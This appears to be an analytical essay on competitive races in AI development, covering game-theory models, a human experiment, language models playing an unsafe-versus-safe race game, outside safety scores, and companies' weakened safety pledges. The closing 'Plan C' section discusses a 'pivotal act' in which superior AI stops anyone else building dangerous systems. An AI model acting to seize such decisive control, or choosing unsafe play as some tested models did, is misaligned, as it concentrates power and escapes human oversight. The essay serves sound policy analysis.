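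This table gives a developer's payoff for one round, first as a formula and then with b = 4, c = 1 and s = 1.5.

| | Rival works safely | Rival works unsafely |
|---|---|---|
| Developer works safely | b/2 − c = 1 | b/(s + 1) − c = 0.6 |
| Developer works unsafely | sb/(s + 1) = 2.4 | b/2 = 2 |

Unsafe work earns more than safe work whatever the rival does, but inspections and the risk of disaster can change that. If inspectors catch a developer working unsafely, it loses that round's revenue, and a rival that isn't caught gets the whole market. If they catch half of all unsafe work, safe work earns more against an unsafe rival (1.8 versus 1.5), although unsafe work still earns more against a safe one (1.2 versus 1). A developer that always works unsafely also has a probability r of losing everything it has earned in a disaster, and one that works unsafely half the time faces half that risk.

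Han and colleagues simulate a population of developers who copy whoever is doing better. Some always work safely, some never do, and some start safely and then do whatever their rival did in the previous round. If the final prize is much larger than the market revenue, the outcome depends on two calculations.

The first is about what would be best for the developers as a group. Two safe developers split the prize B after W rounds, so each earns B/(2W) per round. Two unsafe developers reach the prize s times as fast, so each earns sB/(2W) per round, but they keep these earnings only with probability 1 − r. Both do better by being safe when s(1 − r) < 1, or equivalently when r > 1 − 1/s.

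The second calculation shows which behaviour spreads. An unsafe developer that meets a safe one takes the whole prize, worth sB/W per round, and leaves the safe one with almost nothing. If a developer is equally likely to meet either kind, then in units of B/2W, safe work earns 1 against a safe rival and 0 against an unsafe one, a total of 1. Unsafe work earns 2s against a safe rival and s against an unsafe one, a total of 3s, which the developer keeps with probability 1 − r. Safety spreads only when 1 is greater than 3s(1 − r), or when r is above 1 − 1/(3s).

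For s = 1.5, the two thresholds are a 33% and a 78% risk of disaster. Below 33%, the developers are better off racing. Above 78%, fear of disaster keeps them careful without regulation. In between, they would all be better off working safely, but unsafe work takes over. Han and colleagues conclude that regulation helps only in this middle band and can do harm below it. With five developers, the band stretches from 33% to 94%, because one reckless developer can take the prize from all the others.

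There is some reason to doubt the lower threshold, because it counts payoffs per round, which makes reaching the prize in two-thirds of the time as good as winning a prize 50% larger. That might be reasonable for a company that can go straight on to another race, but not when the prize can be won only once. If developers cared only about their total payoff, they would be better off at any level of risk if they all worked safely, but unsafe work would spread whenever the risk was below 67%. The calculation also counts only the developers' earnings. If a disaster hurts the public too, a race that benefits the developers can be bad for everyone else.

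The distance to the prize has a large effect in this model. When the prize is so distant that market revenue matters more, unsafe developers no longer benefit from working faster, and inspection becomes a strong deterrent. With the payoffs in the table and no inspection, developers who copy their rivals' behaviour cause safe work to spread once the risk is above 25%, although the group would earn more by working unsafely until the risk reached 50%. Han and colleagues suggest that governments might encourage risk-taking between those two levels. When the prize is close, losing a round's revenue to an inspector matters little. A fairly safe market could therefore become a dangerous race just because developers came to believe that the prize was near.

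### Racing into a shared catastrophe

In the main version of that game, a disaster harms only the developer that took the risk. Han and colleagues tried another version in which it wipes out the safe rival's earnings too, but the band did not change, because a safe developer that has lost the race has almost no earnings to lose.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by the finance scholar Tan (December 2025, revised May 2026), models two players close to deploying an AI that will give everything to whoever deploys first. If the AI turns out to be misaligned, both suffer the same catastrophe, whichever of them deployed it.

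Suppose that deployment costs 1, the prize is worth 5, the AI has a 90% chance of being safe, and each player would lose 100 in a catastrophe. A player that deploys first can expect 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 100 − 1, or −6.5. A player whose rival deploys first can expect −0.1 × 100, or −10. Both players would get 0 if nobody deployed, but they race because deploying first is better than letting the rival do so.

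The expected catastrophe subtracts 10 from both figures, so it doesn't change the difference between them. Even if it subtracted a million from each, deploying first would still be better by 3.5. Tan calls this the cancellation effect. In the example, players race whenever the prize is worth more than 1.1, but deployment is worth its risks to the player only if the prize is above 12.2. Tan calls the range between those values the "suicide region". A worse catastrophe widens it by raising the upper limit but not the lower one. In Tan's account, nuclear deterrence works differently because a country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive, so more destructive weapons make a first strike less attractive.

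The weak point is the assumption that the rival will deploy if the player doesn't. In the example, a player certain that its rival would hold back would do best to hold back too, because it would get 0 instead of −6.5. Tan acknowledges a related result by Abraham, Kavner and Moon of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They found in 2025 that mutual restraint can be stable if the harm to a player from a misaligned AI would exceed its gain from being first. Their players decide before a race starts, whereas Tan's are already in one.

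In the example, a player that expects to come first whenever it tries should hold back once it sees at least a 35% chance that its rival will hold back for good. If the loss from a catastrophe is 1,000 instead of 100, a 3.5% chance is enough. The cancellation is therefore complete only when a player sees no chance that the other side will hold back. If it sees even a small chance, a worse catastrophe gives it a stronger reason to wait, as Grace would expect. Tan predicts that a limited AI disaster would do little to stop the race, because it would only raise people's estimates of the damage. That seems too pessimistic if such a disaster also made each side think the other was more likely to stop.

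Reliable monitoring can provide some of that hope. Tan expects it to calm the race while both sides are far from able to deploy. Near the end it could have the opposite effect, because a player that learned its rival was about to win might rush out an unsafe system.

The race gets worse if each player thinks it is the more careful one. Suppose a player gives its own AI a 90% chance of being safe and its rival's only 80%. Its expected harm from losing is now 20 instead of 10, so it would rather deploy first even if the AI were worth nothing. The expected harms from winning and losing no longer cancel, and a worse catastrophe is now a reason to hurry. Tan thinks the leaders of Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI have all reasoned this way. If a player is right about being safer and its rival really would deploy, going first does reduce the danger. But both players may act on this belief, and at most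 one of them can be right.

### Sharing the prize

A windfall clause is a promise to share extreme profits from AI. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed it in 2020, and Tan uses it to make losing less frightening. In the example, the value at which players start to race depends on the loser's share as follows.

| Loser's share of the prize | Players race if the prize is worth more than |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 |
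| 10% | 1.4 |
| 25% | 2.2 |
| 40% | 5.6 |
| 45% | 11.1 |
| 47.6% | 23.3 |
| 50% | they never race |

If the winner gives the loser 47.6% of the prize, players deploy only when the prize justifies the danger to both of them together. A worse catastrophe would push that share closer to half. Sharing a modest part of the prize has very little effect, which is discouraging because winners seldom want to give up nearly half of what they have won.

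Sharing the prize has a steadier effect in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, where it lowers enmity (e). If the winner gets two-thirds of the prize and the loser a third, losing is half as good as winning, so e falls from 1 to 0.5. With a gap of 0.2, the leader's safety then doubles from 0.2 to 0.4.

Sharing the prize discourages racing much more when the money goes to the rival than when it goes to the public, because it gives the rival a reason to accept defeat. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted to spread the benefits of AI for the common good. If the winner in Tan's example gave half the prize to the public and nothing to its rival, the racing threshold would only double, from 1.1 to 2.2. Between countries, paying the public and paying the rival overlap, provided that each government cares about the money its people would receive.

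A larger problem is that governments fear losing control of their own territory as well as losing profits, and no payment would make up for that loss of control. A winner as powerful as the one Tan describes could also refuse to pay. The competitors would have to make a binding promise before anyone knew who would win, and they would need a way to enforce it that still worked afterward.

Tan also considers a form of liability in which a developer would put up money in advance and forfeit it for deploying without a safety certificate. To discourage every deployment that isn't worth the risk to both players, the deposit would have to be twice the loss each would suffer in a catastrophe. No one could put up that much against a global catastrophe, so Tan recommends liability mainly for disasters that people would survive.

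### When competition leaves safety intact

Competing companies in most industries sell reasonably safe products. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, ask why AI might be different. In other industries, customers usually pay more for safety, accidents damage a company's reputation, courts award compensation, and regulators impose rules. If customers knew exactly how dangerous each product was and markets worked well, companies would invest as much in safety as society wanted.

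AI companies face the same incentives in a weaker form. Customers can't easily judge how safe a complex model is, so they can't reward the safer one. An unsafe model can also harm people who never bought it. Askell and colleagues compare this with a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens with a possible brake fault, which endangered pedestrians as well as drivers. A company has too little reason to prevent harm to outsiders unless the law makes it pay for it.

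Even so, companies won't cut much safety for speed if speed isn't worth much. Being first is often less valuable than it looks, because later companies can copy the leader's research, learn what customers want and wait until the regulations are clear. Askell and colleagues cite work arguing that these advantages often outweigh those of going first, and they call their own scenario, in which being first is at least moderately valuable, pessimistic. They also point out that AI development may have no finish line. Companies would then race indefinitely to stay ahead, and one with a large lead would have little reason to give up safety for speed.

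If being first does matter, Askell and colleagues list five conditions that help companies cooperate on safety:

- Developers trust one another.
- Cooperation brings large gains to everyone.
- A company loses little if it cooperates and others don't.
- A company gains little by cheating while others cooperate.
- Everyone loses heavily if everyone cheats.

The last of these seems to contradict Tan's claim that a shared loss makes no difference. Both can be right, because the 35% calculation suggests that a shared loss encourages restraint only if developers have some trust that their rivals will show restraint too.

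Askell and colleagues mostly treat companies as if they cared only about profit. They don't believe this but use it as a kind of worst case, and they warn that treating companies this way can be self-fulfilling. Tan's model has the same problem, because a player is most likely to race when it is convinced that its rival will.

### People playing the race

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in such a game. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished. Each played a company competing with one other. In every round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe, which moved them a step and a half. Their choices earned them 1, 0.6, 2.4 or 2 points a round, as in Han and colleagues' payoff table. From the fifth round on, each round had a 20% chance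 of being the last. Whoever had gone furthest won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

Unsafe choices created a risk that a winner would lose everything earned in the race. For someone who always chose Unsafe, the risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. It was proportionally lower for people who sometimes chose Safe.

The main analysis covered 338 people in 172 pairs and left out the first round. Players chose Unsafe 64% of the time in the 10% group and 56% of the time in both the 60% and 90% groups. Before collecting data, the researchers had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, and that a separate test of attitudes to risk would help predict who chose Unsafe. The results supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10% group later, and its rate of Unsafe choices was higher by a small but statistically significant amount.

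The payoffs may explain why the risk level mattered so little. In a nine-round race between two players who always choose Safe, each earns 59 points. If one player chooses Unsafe once, that player wins outright and can expect about 99 points, even in the 90% group. But if both always choose Unsafe in that group, each can expect only about 7. A player always gains by being slightly less careful than a careful rival, but if both keep responding in kind, they end up far worse off than if both had stayed safe.

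The odds that a player would choose Unsafe were more than twice as high if the opponent had just done so. This was the strongest pattern in the data, but the researchers found it in an exploratory analysis after their predictions had failed. They warn that it does not prove one player's choice caused the other's.

The result in the paper's title is much shakier. After rounds in which both players had chosen Safe, those who were behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe than those who were ahead. This difference is just statistically significant in one version of the full analysis (p = 0.048, below the usual threshold of 0.05) but not in the other (p = 0.113). After rounds in which a player had chosen Unsafe, the estimates show the opposite pattern, with players who were ahead more likely to choose it again. The rules also gave players who were behind less to fear, because only someone who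 won or tied could suffer a setback. In real AI development, a careless developer in second place can cause an accident without winning.

The experiment can't show how much competition contributed, because every player had a rival. To measure that, researchers would need a group that faced the same choices without one.

### Language models playing the race

In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had seven language models play the same game against copies of themselves. They compared 60 sequences of play from each model with 340 from the human experiment. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time. The rate was 17% for OpenAI's small GPT-5-nano, 22% for Claude Sonnet 5, 33% for Claude Opus 5, 54% for GPT-5.4-nano, and from 73% to 83% for the three Gemini models.

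Individual people varied widely, whereas most of the models stuck to a few patterns. The researchers found eleven common types of play that covered 87% of the sequences, and human players used all eleven. Claude Opus 5's games all fell into two of them. It chose Unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10% and almost never when the maximum was 90%. GPT-5-nano's choices hardly changed with the risk level.

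Claude Opus 5 behaved rather like the simulated players of evolutionary game theory. According to Pham and colleagues, simulated players choose Unsafe 99% of the time at a maximum risk of 10%, 98% at 60% and 2% at 90%. People chose it 64%, 56% and 56% of the time at the same risk levels, a much smaller change. The mathematical models may be right about which way incentives push people but greatly overestimate how sharply people respond.

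Instructions affected the language models' choices far more than people's attitudes to risk affected theirs. When the prompt described the company's executive as a keen risk-taker instead of a very cautious person, the rate of Unsafe play rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. If developers ever let AI agents make such decisions, the wording of the agents' instructions could matter more than the state of the race.

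GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16% of the time in games with three players, 27% with four and 22% with five. GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84% and 87%. Neither model showed the steady rise that a theorist might expect from extra rivals, but there were only ten races for each combination of model, risk level and group size, and the payoffs changed with the number of players.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. The researchers tested comprehension in a different, much smaller model, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. It correctly answered 97% of questions about the rules, but only 22% of those about how a round would change the state of play and 17% of those about expected payoffs. The seven models in the main comparison may have done better, but a low rate of Unsafe choices is weak evidence of caution when a model may not have followed the state of play.

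### What an idealised game can't show about companies

All these games have a rule that safety reduces speed, so none of them can test whether it really does. Some safety work may help a developer compete, as Kahn suggests when he says that Anthropic's made its models more reliable. Competition would encourage that kind of work and discourage only precautions that customers don't notice or value.

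The players also know the odds. Someone in the 90% group could see the risk rise on the screen after every Unsafe choice. A developer has no such display, and its managers may believe that the risk is tiny. They might then skip precautions even without competitors. Someone who saw only their behaviour could easily mistake this for a race to the bottom, although reducing competition would not fix it.

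Unlike a single player, a company has researchers who can resign, a board that can replace the chief executive, and customers who can go elsewhere. People in the experiment couldn't talk to their rivals, sign an agreement or ask a regulator to step in, so their results are weak evidence about whether an agreement between developers would hold. They could lose at most a few pounds, and their choices couldn't harm a third party.

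To measure how much competition lowers safety at OpenAI or Google, researchers would need to know what each company would do without rivals, which nobody can observe. The best available substitute is to check whether developers cut their safety spending when a competitor catches up.

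## What developers spend on safety and which promises they keep

The public record is too fragmentary to show whether developers cut safety spending when a competitor catches up. That would take comparable figures for each company over several years. Developers publish safety documents and name some of their safety teams, but they rarely say how many people or chips those teams have. Their promises are easier to track, because anyone can compare the original wording with what the company later did.

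### What outsiders can measure

For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), the Future of Life Institute asked nine developers how many of their technical staff worked mainly on safety research. Five replied, and only Z.ai, a Chinese company, gave a number. It had at least ten people working on immediate problems, such as stopping users from tricking a model into ignoring its rules. OpenAI and Anthropic listed their safety teams and projects without saying how many people worked on them.

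Even complete headcounts would be hard to compare, because one company might include people who filter a chatbot's answers while another counts only those who study whether models deceive their overseers. Departures also get more attention than hires. In August 2024, Fortune (2024) named eight safety researchers who had left OpenAI, including co-founder John Schulman. Such a list can reveal discontent, but it doesn't show how many replacements the company hired.

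Computing power may be a better measure, since researchers need chips to run experiments on large models. In August 2026 OpenAI said that new safety monitoring added about 20% to its computing costs (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). If that means 20 extra units for every 100 units of ordinary work, monitoring uses a sixth of the total. That is a large share, but it goes to watching current models, not to research into controlling future ones. Some computing is also hard to classify, because training a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, makes it both safer and easier to sell.

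The time spent testing a model before public release does not account for risks from using it inside the company first. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testers had finished their work only after many of its own teams were using the model. A month of testing before the public launch would not prevent harm an agent had already caused on the company's network. Testing time is also an imperfect measure because a week of automated tests may cover more than a month of manual ones.

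Rules about testing matter only if managers follow them. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in 2026 that Altman once told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board. When asked whether he had been telling the truth, she said no (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). This is one person's account of one model, given in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, but nobody could have learned what she described from a published testing schedule.

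A company that looks harder for problems will have more of them to report, so a long published risk report might come from a more dangerous model or a more honest developer. Outsiders also see only what the company publishes, and Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most useful.

### Scores from outside

The Future of Life Institute gave seven experts a file of evidence on each company, covering 37 indicators in six areas. The file covered events up to 3 June 2026. The experts graded the areas they knew about against an absolute standard, and the institute averaged their grades. A score of 4 is an A. The table leaves out two of the six areas, current harms and governance.

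| Company | Overall score | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | C+ | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | C | D | B- |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | D- | F | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | D | F | D |
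| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | D- |

The industry did worst on "existential safety", which means preparing for AI that could match or exceed human abilities. The reviewers thought that even the top three companies had no explicit strategy for it, but scored them above the rest for their research and their support of outside researchers.

The three American companies with the strongest models also have the best scores. This fits the theory that developers who are behind take more risks, but there are other explanations. The leaders can afford larger safety teams, and a company with a weaker model may need fewer precautions. Chinese developers also work under state rules that put less emphasis on publishing a safety policy. A single round of grades isn't enough to separate these explanations.

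The grades also depend heavily on what companies disclose. The institute couldn't verify what companies told it, and often couldn't tell whether a company had poor safety practices or just hadn't publicized its work. The institute isn't neutral, either. Two of the ten indicators for information sharing are whether a company answered the institute's own survey and whether it endorsed the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, which the institute published. These two indicators can't have affected the overall scores much, but they reflect agreement with the institute more than safety.

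A narrower approach is to check companies against their own promises. In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House on matters such as testing, security and public reporting. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) splits these into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scores each company on what it had published by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, Apple lowest at 13%, and the average was 53%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading developers, had the six highest scores, all at least 60%.

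Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the internal numbers that a thief would need to copy a model. The average score was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. Wang and colleagues gave a zero wherever they found no public evidence, but a company might sensibly keep its defences secret. Some of the companies hardly develop models at all, so they have little to protect. The low scores therefore may not be the result of competition, even though customers don't see this kind of security and won't pay for it.

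The study also can't show whether the commitments changed anything, because companies may already have been doing what they promised. OpenAI, the study's top scorer, had by then disbanded the team at the centre of its most specific safety pledge, though that pledge wasn't one of the White House commitments.

### OpenAI's fifth of its computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI created a "Superalignment" team to work out how to control AI far more capable than people. It set a four-year deadline and promised the effort "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date" (*Introducing Superalignment*, 2023). The pledge was for a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, spread over four years. OpenAI was sure to acquire much more in that time, so the team's share of the total would be less than a fifth.

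In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024), one person familiar with the team's work says nobody told the team how to calculate the 20%. It might have meant 20% every year, 5% every year, or almost nothing until the fourth year. If OpenAI's total computing power doubled each year from its 2023 level, the first two readings would give alignment these shares of the total.

| Reading of the promise | First year | Fourth year | All four years |
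|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the 2023 amount every year | 20% | 2.5% | 5.3% |
| 5% of the 2023 amount every year | 5% | 0.6% | 1.3% |

Six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received close to 20% of the 2023 amount. Managers also routinely refused its requests for extra chips between quarterly budgets. In May 2024 its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI, and the company disbanded the remaining team of about 25. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

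OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. After Leike's criticism, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that they wanted rigorous testing and a tight feedback loop, which Kahn took to mean more work on models under development and less on theories about future ones. This doesn't explain why the team was short of computing power while the promise still stood, though it may be a reasonable research strategy. OpenAI's best defence is that it said in the announcement that it expected many teams to contribute, so alignment work elsewhere in the company might count towards the 20%, but it would have to publish the figures to show this.

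Five of Kahn's sources said the safety team's chip shortage became worse after November 2023, when Sutskever voted to remove Altman as chief executive and the staff forced the board to reinstate him. Sutskever never returned to work, and the team lost the only member with enough influence to win arguments over chips. A sixth source said the shortage had existed from the start. Rivals were also catching up during these months, with Google releasing its first Gemini models in December 2023 and Anthropic releasing Claude 3 in March 2024. This competition probably made chips more valuable to the teams building products, but internal politics was the reason the safety team had so little power to demand its share.

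### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It set out levels of dangerous capability, which Anthropic called AI Safety Levels, and the safeguards each would require. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if a model was about to reach the next level before the safeguards were ready. In the original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety procedures fall behind. The commitment didn't depend on what other developers did.

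Three revisions followed, in October 2024 and in March and May 2025. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic released version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which dropped the commitment to pause. The company now says only that it will consider a pause, depending on what its competitors are doing, and the policy includes an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Anthropic also promises to tell the public more about its risks than before, through regular risk reports with provision for outside review.

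Anthropic blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost. The company argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the world might become less safe. *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) reports that the company had expected the industry to agree about the risks, but it hadn't.

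This is the clearest case of a developer saying that competition made it weaken a safety promise. But the argument about careless rivals was just as strong in 2023, when Anthropic already had competitors that had made no such promise. Only its hope that they would follow has changed. The complaint about regulation also needs qualifying, because GovAI notes that safety policies like Anthropic's became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. A company that wanted to drop a promise for other reasons would also find it convenient to blame its competitors.

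Other developers made similar changes. OpenAI's current framework lets it adjust its requirements if competitors behave differently, and Google DeepMind and Meta also weakened or abandoned earlier pause commitments, according to the Future of Life Institute. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) says the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have built a lasting replacement. When every developer makes its precautions depend on everyone else's, one careless company can give all the others a reason to drop theirs. One of the institute's reviewers blamed Anthropic's retreat for weakening safety frameworks across the industry.

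Anthropic has kept revising the policy and lists three more versions in April and May 2026. It issued four versions in the policy's first 29 months and another four in 13 weeks. Frequent revisions don't always weaken the rules, and the company publishes marked-up copies that show each change. But outsiders can't rely on a rule that its author can rewrite at short notice. The blogger Mowshowitz argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that a company loses trust when it walks back a promise, even if it has a strong reason.

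The argument resumed in October 2026, when Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode listed Anthropic's lapses, including the dropped pause commitment and a second, weaker safety framework with no binding rules on how the company uses models internally. Amodei replied that both changes were necessary for flexibility. He also listed things Anthropic had done for safety at a commercial cost. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the list, which includes strict filters against biological misuse, a delay to the release of its Mythos model, a refusal to sell to Chinese-owned companies, and support for California's AI safety law when regulation was unpopular.

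Mowshowitz accepts that these cost Anthropic a lot, though he thinks other considerations compelled it to act in several cases. The list is good evidence that the company will sometimes give up money for safety. It doesn't replace the promise, because Anthropic chose each sacrifice at the time, and the promise was meant to remove that choice when stopping would be most expensive. Still, a written promise may be a poor guide to who will stop. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused some of its frontier training in August 2026, while Anthropic saw no need to.

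### Google's promise to publish

Only one of the eight White House commitments required companies to publish anything. In July 2023 Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and four others promised to report publicly on their models' capabilities, limitations and safety tests. But the commitments covered only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". On a literal reading, a company that released a model slightly weaker than a rival's best would not have to publish a report. Wang and colleagues note that when eight more companies signed in September, the White House changed the comparison to each company's own most advanced model.

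Google publishes safety information about its models, but it told the Future of Life Institute that it had made "very minor fine-tuning changes" to Gemini 3.1 Pro after the final safety tests and hadn't mentioned them in the model's published summary. Google said that its full safety reports contain more detail and cited its report on Gemini 3.0 Pro as an example, which it considered its last "new" flagship model for this purpose.

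The changes may well have been harmless, but readers of the summary couldn't tell that the published results came from a slightly different model. Anthropic, Meta and Z.ai told the institute that they had released the same version they tested. Google also decides for itself which models are new enough for a full report. A company can fall short on disclosure simply because its rules allow it, and nothing in Google's answer suggests that competition forced it to publish less.

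Google's framework is just as flexible about warning governments. The company says it will "aim to" share relevant information with the authorities, where that would help, if a model poses a serious risk to public safety that Google hasn't dealt with. OpenAI reported that it had no written policy requiring it to notify anyone.

### A race between protein scientists

None of these cases isolates the effect of competition, because each company had many reasons for what it did. The economists Hill and Stein (2025) came closer in *Race to the Bottom*, a study of structural biologists, who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and deposit them in a public database. The first team to publish gets most of the credit. The database contains objective measures of each structure's quality, such as how finely the experiment resolved it and how well the finished model fits the data.

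Hill and Stein used what was already known about each protein to predict how often other scientists would cite its structure. They then compared structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th. The higher-ranked structures had about a 10% chance of being part of a race between teams, compared with 6% for the lower-ranked ones. Scientists finished the higher-ranked structures about two and a half months sooner, on projects that typically took nearly 22 months, but the quality of these structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower, roughly the difference between an average structure and one in the bottom quarter.

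Hill and Stein tested whether important proteins were simply harder to work on by adjusting for each protein's size and complexity, but this shrank the quality gap by only a tenth. The same scientists also did worse work on their important projects than on their other ones.

The best comparison is with publicly funded groups whose job was to map as many kinds of protein as possible. They published only about a fifth of their structures in journals and had less reason to worry about being first. As the importance of the structures rose, quality fell less steeply in these groups than among other scientists, which suggests that rushing caused at least part of the loss. In a separate survey experiment, Hill and Stein randomly varied how much competition scientists expected. Those who expected more said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks.

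The 0.7 figure is the whole gap between important and unimportant proteins, and competition may have caused only part of it. Later teams recovered most of the lost quality by repeating the work, which has cost an estimated $1.5 billion to $8.8 billion since 1971.

The study makes it more plausible that competition reduces care even among people who value good work. AI developers could be more careful than these scientists, because customers, courts and regulators can punish a company for a bad product. But a dangerous AI model might do irreversible harm before anyone can fix it, whereas a poor protein structure does little damage before someone improves it.

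### Other explanations for weak safety spending

Some companies may spend little on safety because they think the danger is small. The Future of Life Institute, which ranked Mistral last on safety, says the company's leaders consistently play down the risks of frontier AI. A company with that view would probably spend little even if it had no rivals. But that view can't explain the D+ grades that Anthropic and OpenAI received for existential safety, since the leaders of both have publicly called the danger serious.

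Those companies might lack useful safety projects to fund. Some of the institute's reviewers doubted the industry's favourite methods, including interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. They argued that finding a fault is different from preventing it, so doubling the budget for such research might not make anyone much safer. If Amodei was right that the models of 2023 were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, that would also justify low spending at the time.

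OpenAI's record counts against the explanation that there are too few safety projects. OpenAI said in its 2023 announcement that researchers could already use existing models to study many of the problems. Its Superalignment team also had ambitious projects that it couldn't run without more chips. By Amodei's reasoning, a shortage of projects is an even weaker excuse in 2026.

Pressure from investors is harder to separate from competition, because investors worry more about delays when a rival is close. But it could reduce safety even without a rival, since a company that has raised or borrowed a lot of money has to earn it back. Calvin's complaints include Anthropic's deals for $500 billion of computing power. Amodei regards these deals as ordinary business and points out that they came before his call for the industry to slow down. But the chips cost money whether or not Anthropic uses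 them to train a better model, so a pause would be far more expensive now than when the company first promised one.

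## The case for a careful developer in front: turning a lead into time for safety

A company gives up less by pausing when its nearest rival is far behind, so some people who fear advanced AI still want a developer they trust to be ahead. They assume that somebody will build very powerful AI whether or not any particular company takes part, and that some developers are more careful than others. They conclude that a careful developer should take the lead, pause when its models come close to being dangerous, use its lead to work on safety, and resume just before a rival overtakes it.

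In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that careful developers can greatly reduce the odds of an AI disaster. He says these odds aren't fixed and depend on how developers train their models, how well they can look inside them, and whether they hold a model back when something seems wrong. In *Three Points About AI Safety*, the economics blogger Nicholas Decker (2026) adds that monitoring and delay cost money, and that a company can afford them only if it has some market power and a lead over at least the trailing firms. Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored his post, though he says his views are independent.

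The assumption that somebody will build powerful AI anyway deserves the most scrutiny. If a careful company's withdrawal would delay powerful AI by many years, the company is creating much of the danger it hopes to manage. With several developers at nearly the same level, one withdrawal seems unlikely to prevent powerful AI, but it might still delay it.

### Plan C

The blogger Scott Alexander gave this argument its best-known recent form in the autumn of 2026, in an essay called *Against SURA*. SURA stands for "stop unilaterally, raise awareness", a strategy he opposes. His Plan A is to work for a global pause, and Plan C is what remains if that fails. Vitalik Buterin's reply, *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), summarises Plan C in four steps:

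1. Safety-minded companies race, and widen their lead over the others as much as they can.
2. When AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent, they agree among themselves to pause.
3. They put all their effort into making one AI as safe as possible.
4. They release it at the last moment before less careful companies catch up.

Scott Alexander would prefer a mutual pause that includes governments, according to a passage quoted in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026). His second choice is a pause among the most safety-minded companies. In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, Mowshowitz (2026) disputes much of Alexander's essay but accepts that a global pause probably won't happen, and that many of the futures that turn out well depend on Plan C. But he doubts that campaigning for a pause harms Plan C as much as Alexander thinks.

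Companies that pause together gain time because the leader's nearest competitor stops too, not because their leads add up. Suppose company A is one month ahead of B, and B is five months ahead of C. If A stops alone, B catches up in a month. If A and B both stop, C needs five months to reach B and six to reach A. The agreement fails if B secretly carries on. It may also need government approval, since Amodei warns that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without it.

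OpenAI made a more generous promise in its 2018 charter. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. The charter defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The details are left to case-by-case agreements, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Under this promise, B in the example would stop and also hand its staff and chips to A.

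The clause leaves OpenAI to judge whether a rival is careful enough and close enough. A company that considers itself the most careful will rarely decide that a rival qualifies, and in Tan's race model that belief can be dangerous when several companies hold it. In late 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic were still competing hard, even though both were publishing evidence that AI had begun to do much of their research.

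Plan C also has a gap after the fourth step. Once the careless companies catch up, they can launch a dangerous model even if a safe one already exists. Amodei expects carefully built AI to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or misuse. That is enough only if defenders can keep up with attackers. The alternative is what AI safety writers call a pivotal act, a decisive step such as using superior AI to stop anyone else from building a dangerous system. This would end the race, but it would also give one company, or whoever controls it, power over everybody else.

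### How much time a lead buys

Suppose a developer leads by three months, and rivals save one month by copying its work. The developer can then pause for two months. If AI makes safety research five times as fast, the developer can do ten ordinary months' worth of it during the pause. These numbers are illustrative, and the result depends heavily on them.

| Case | Lead (months) | Lost to copying | Length of pause | Speed of safety research | Ordinary months of research |
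|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic example | 3 | 1 | 2 | 5 times | 10 |
| AI helps less | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 times | 4 |
| Less than a month left to spend | – | – | under 1 | 5 times | under 5 |
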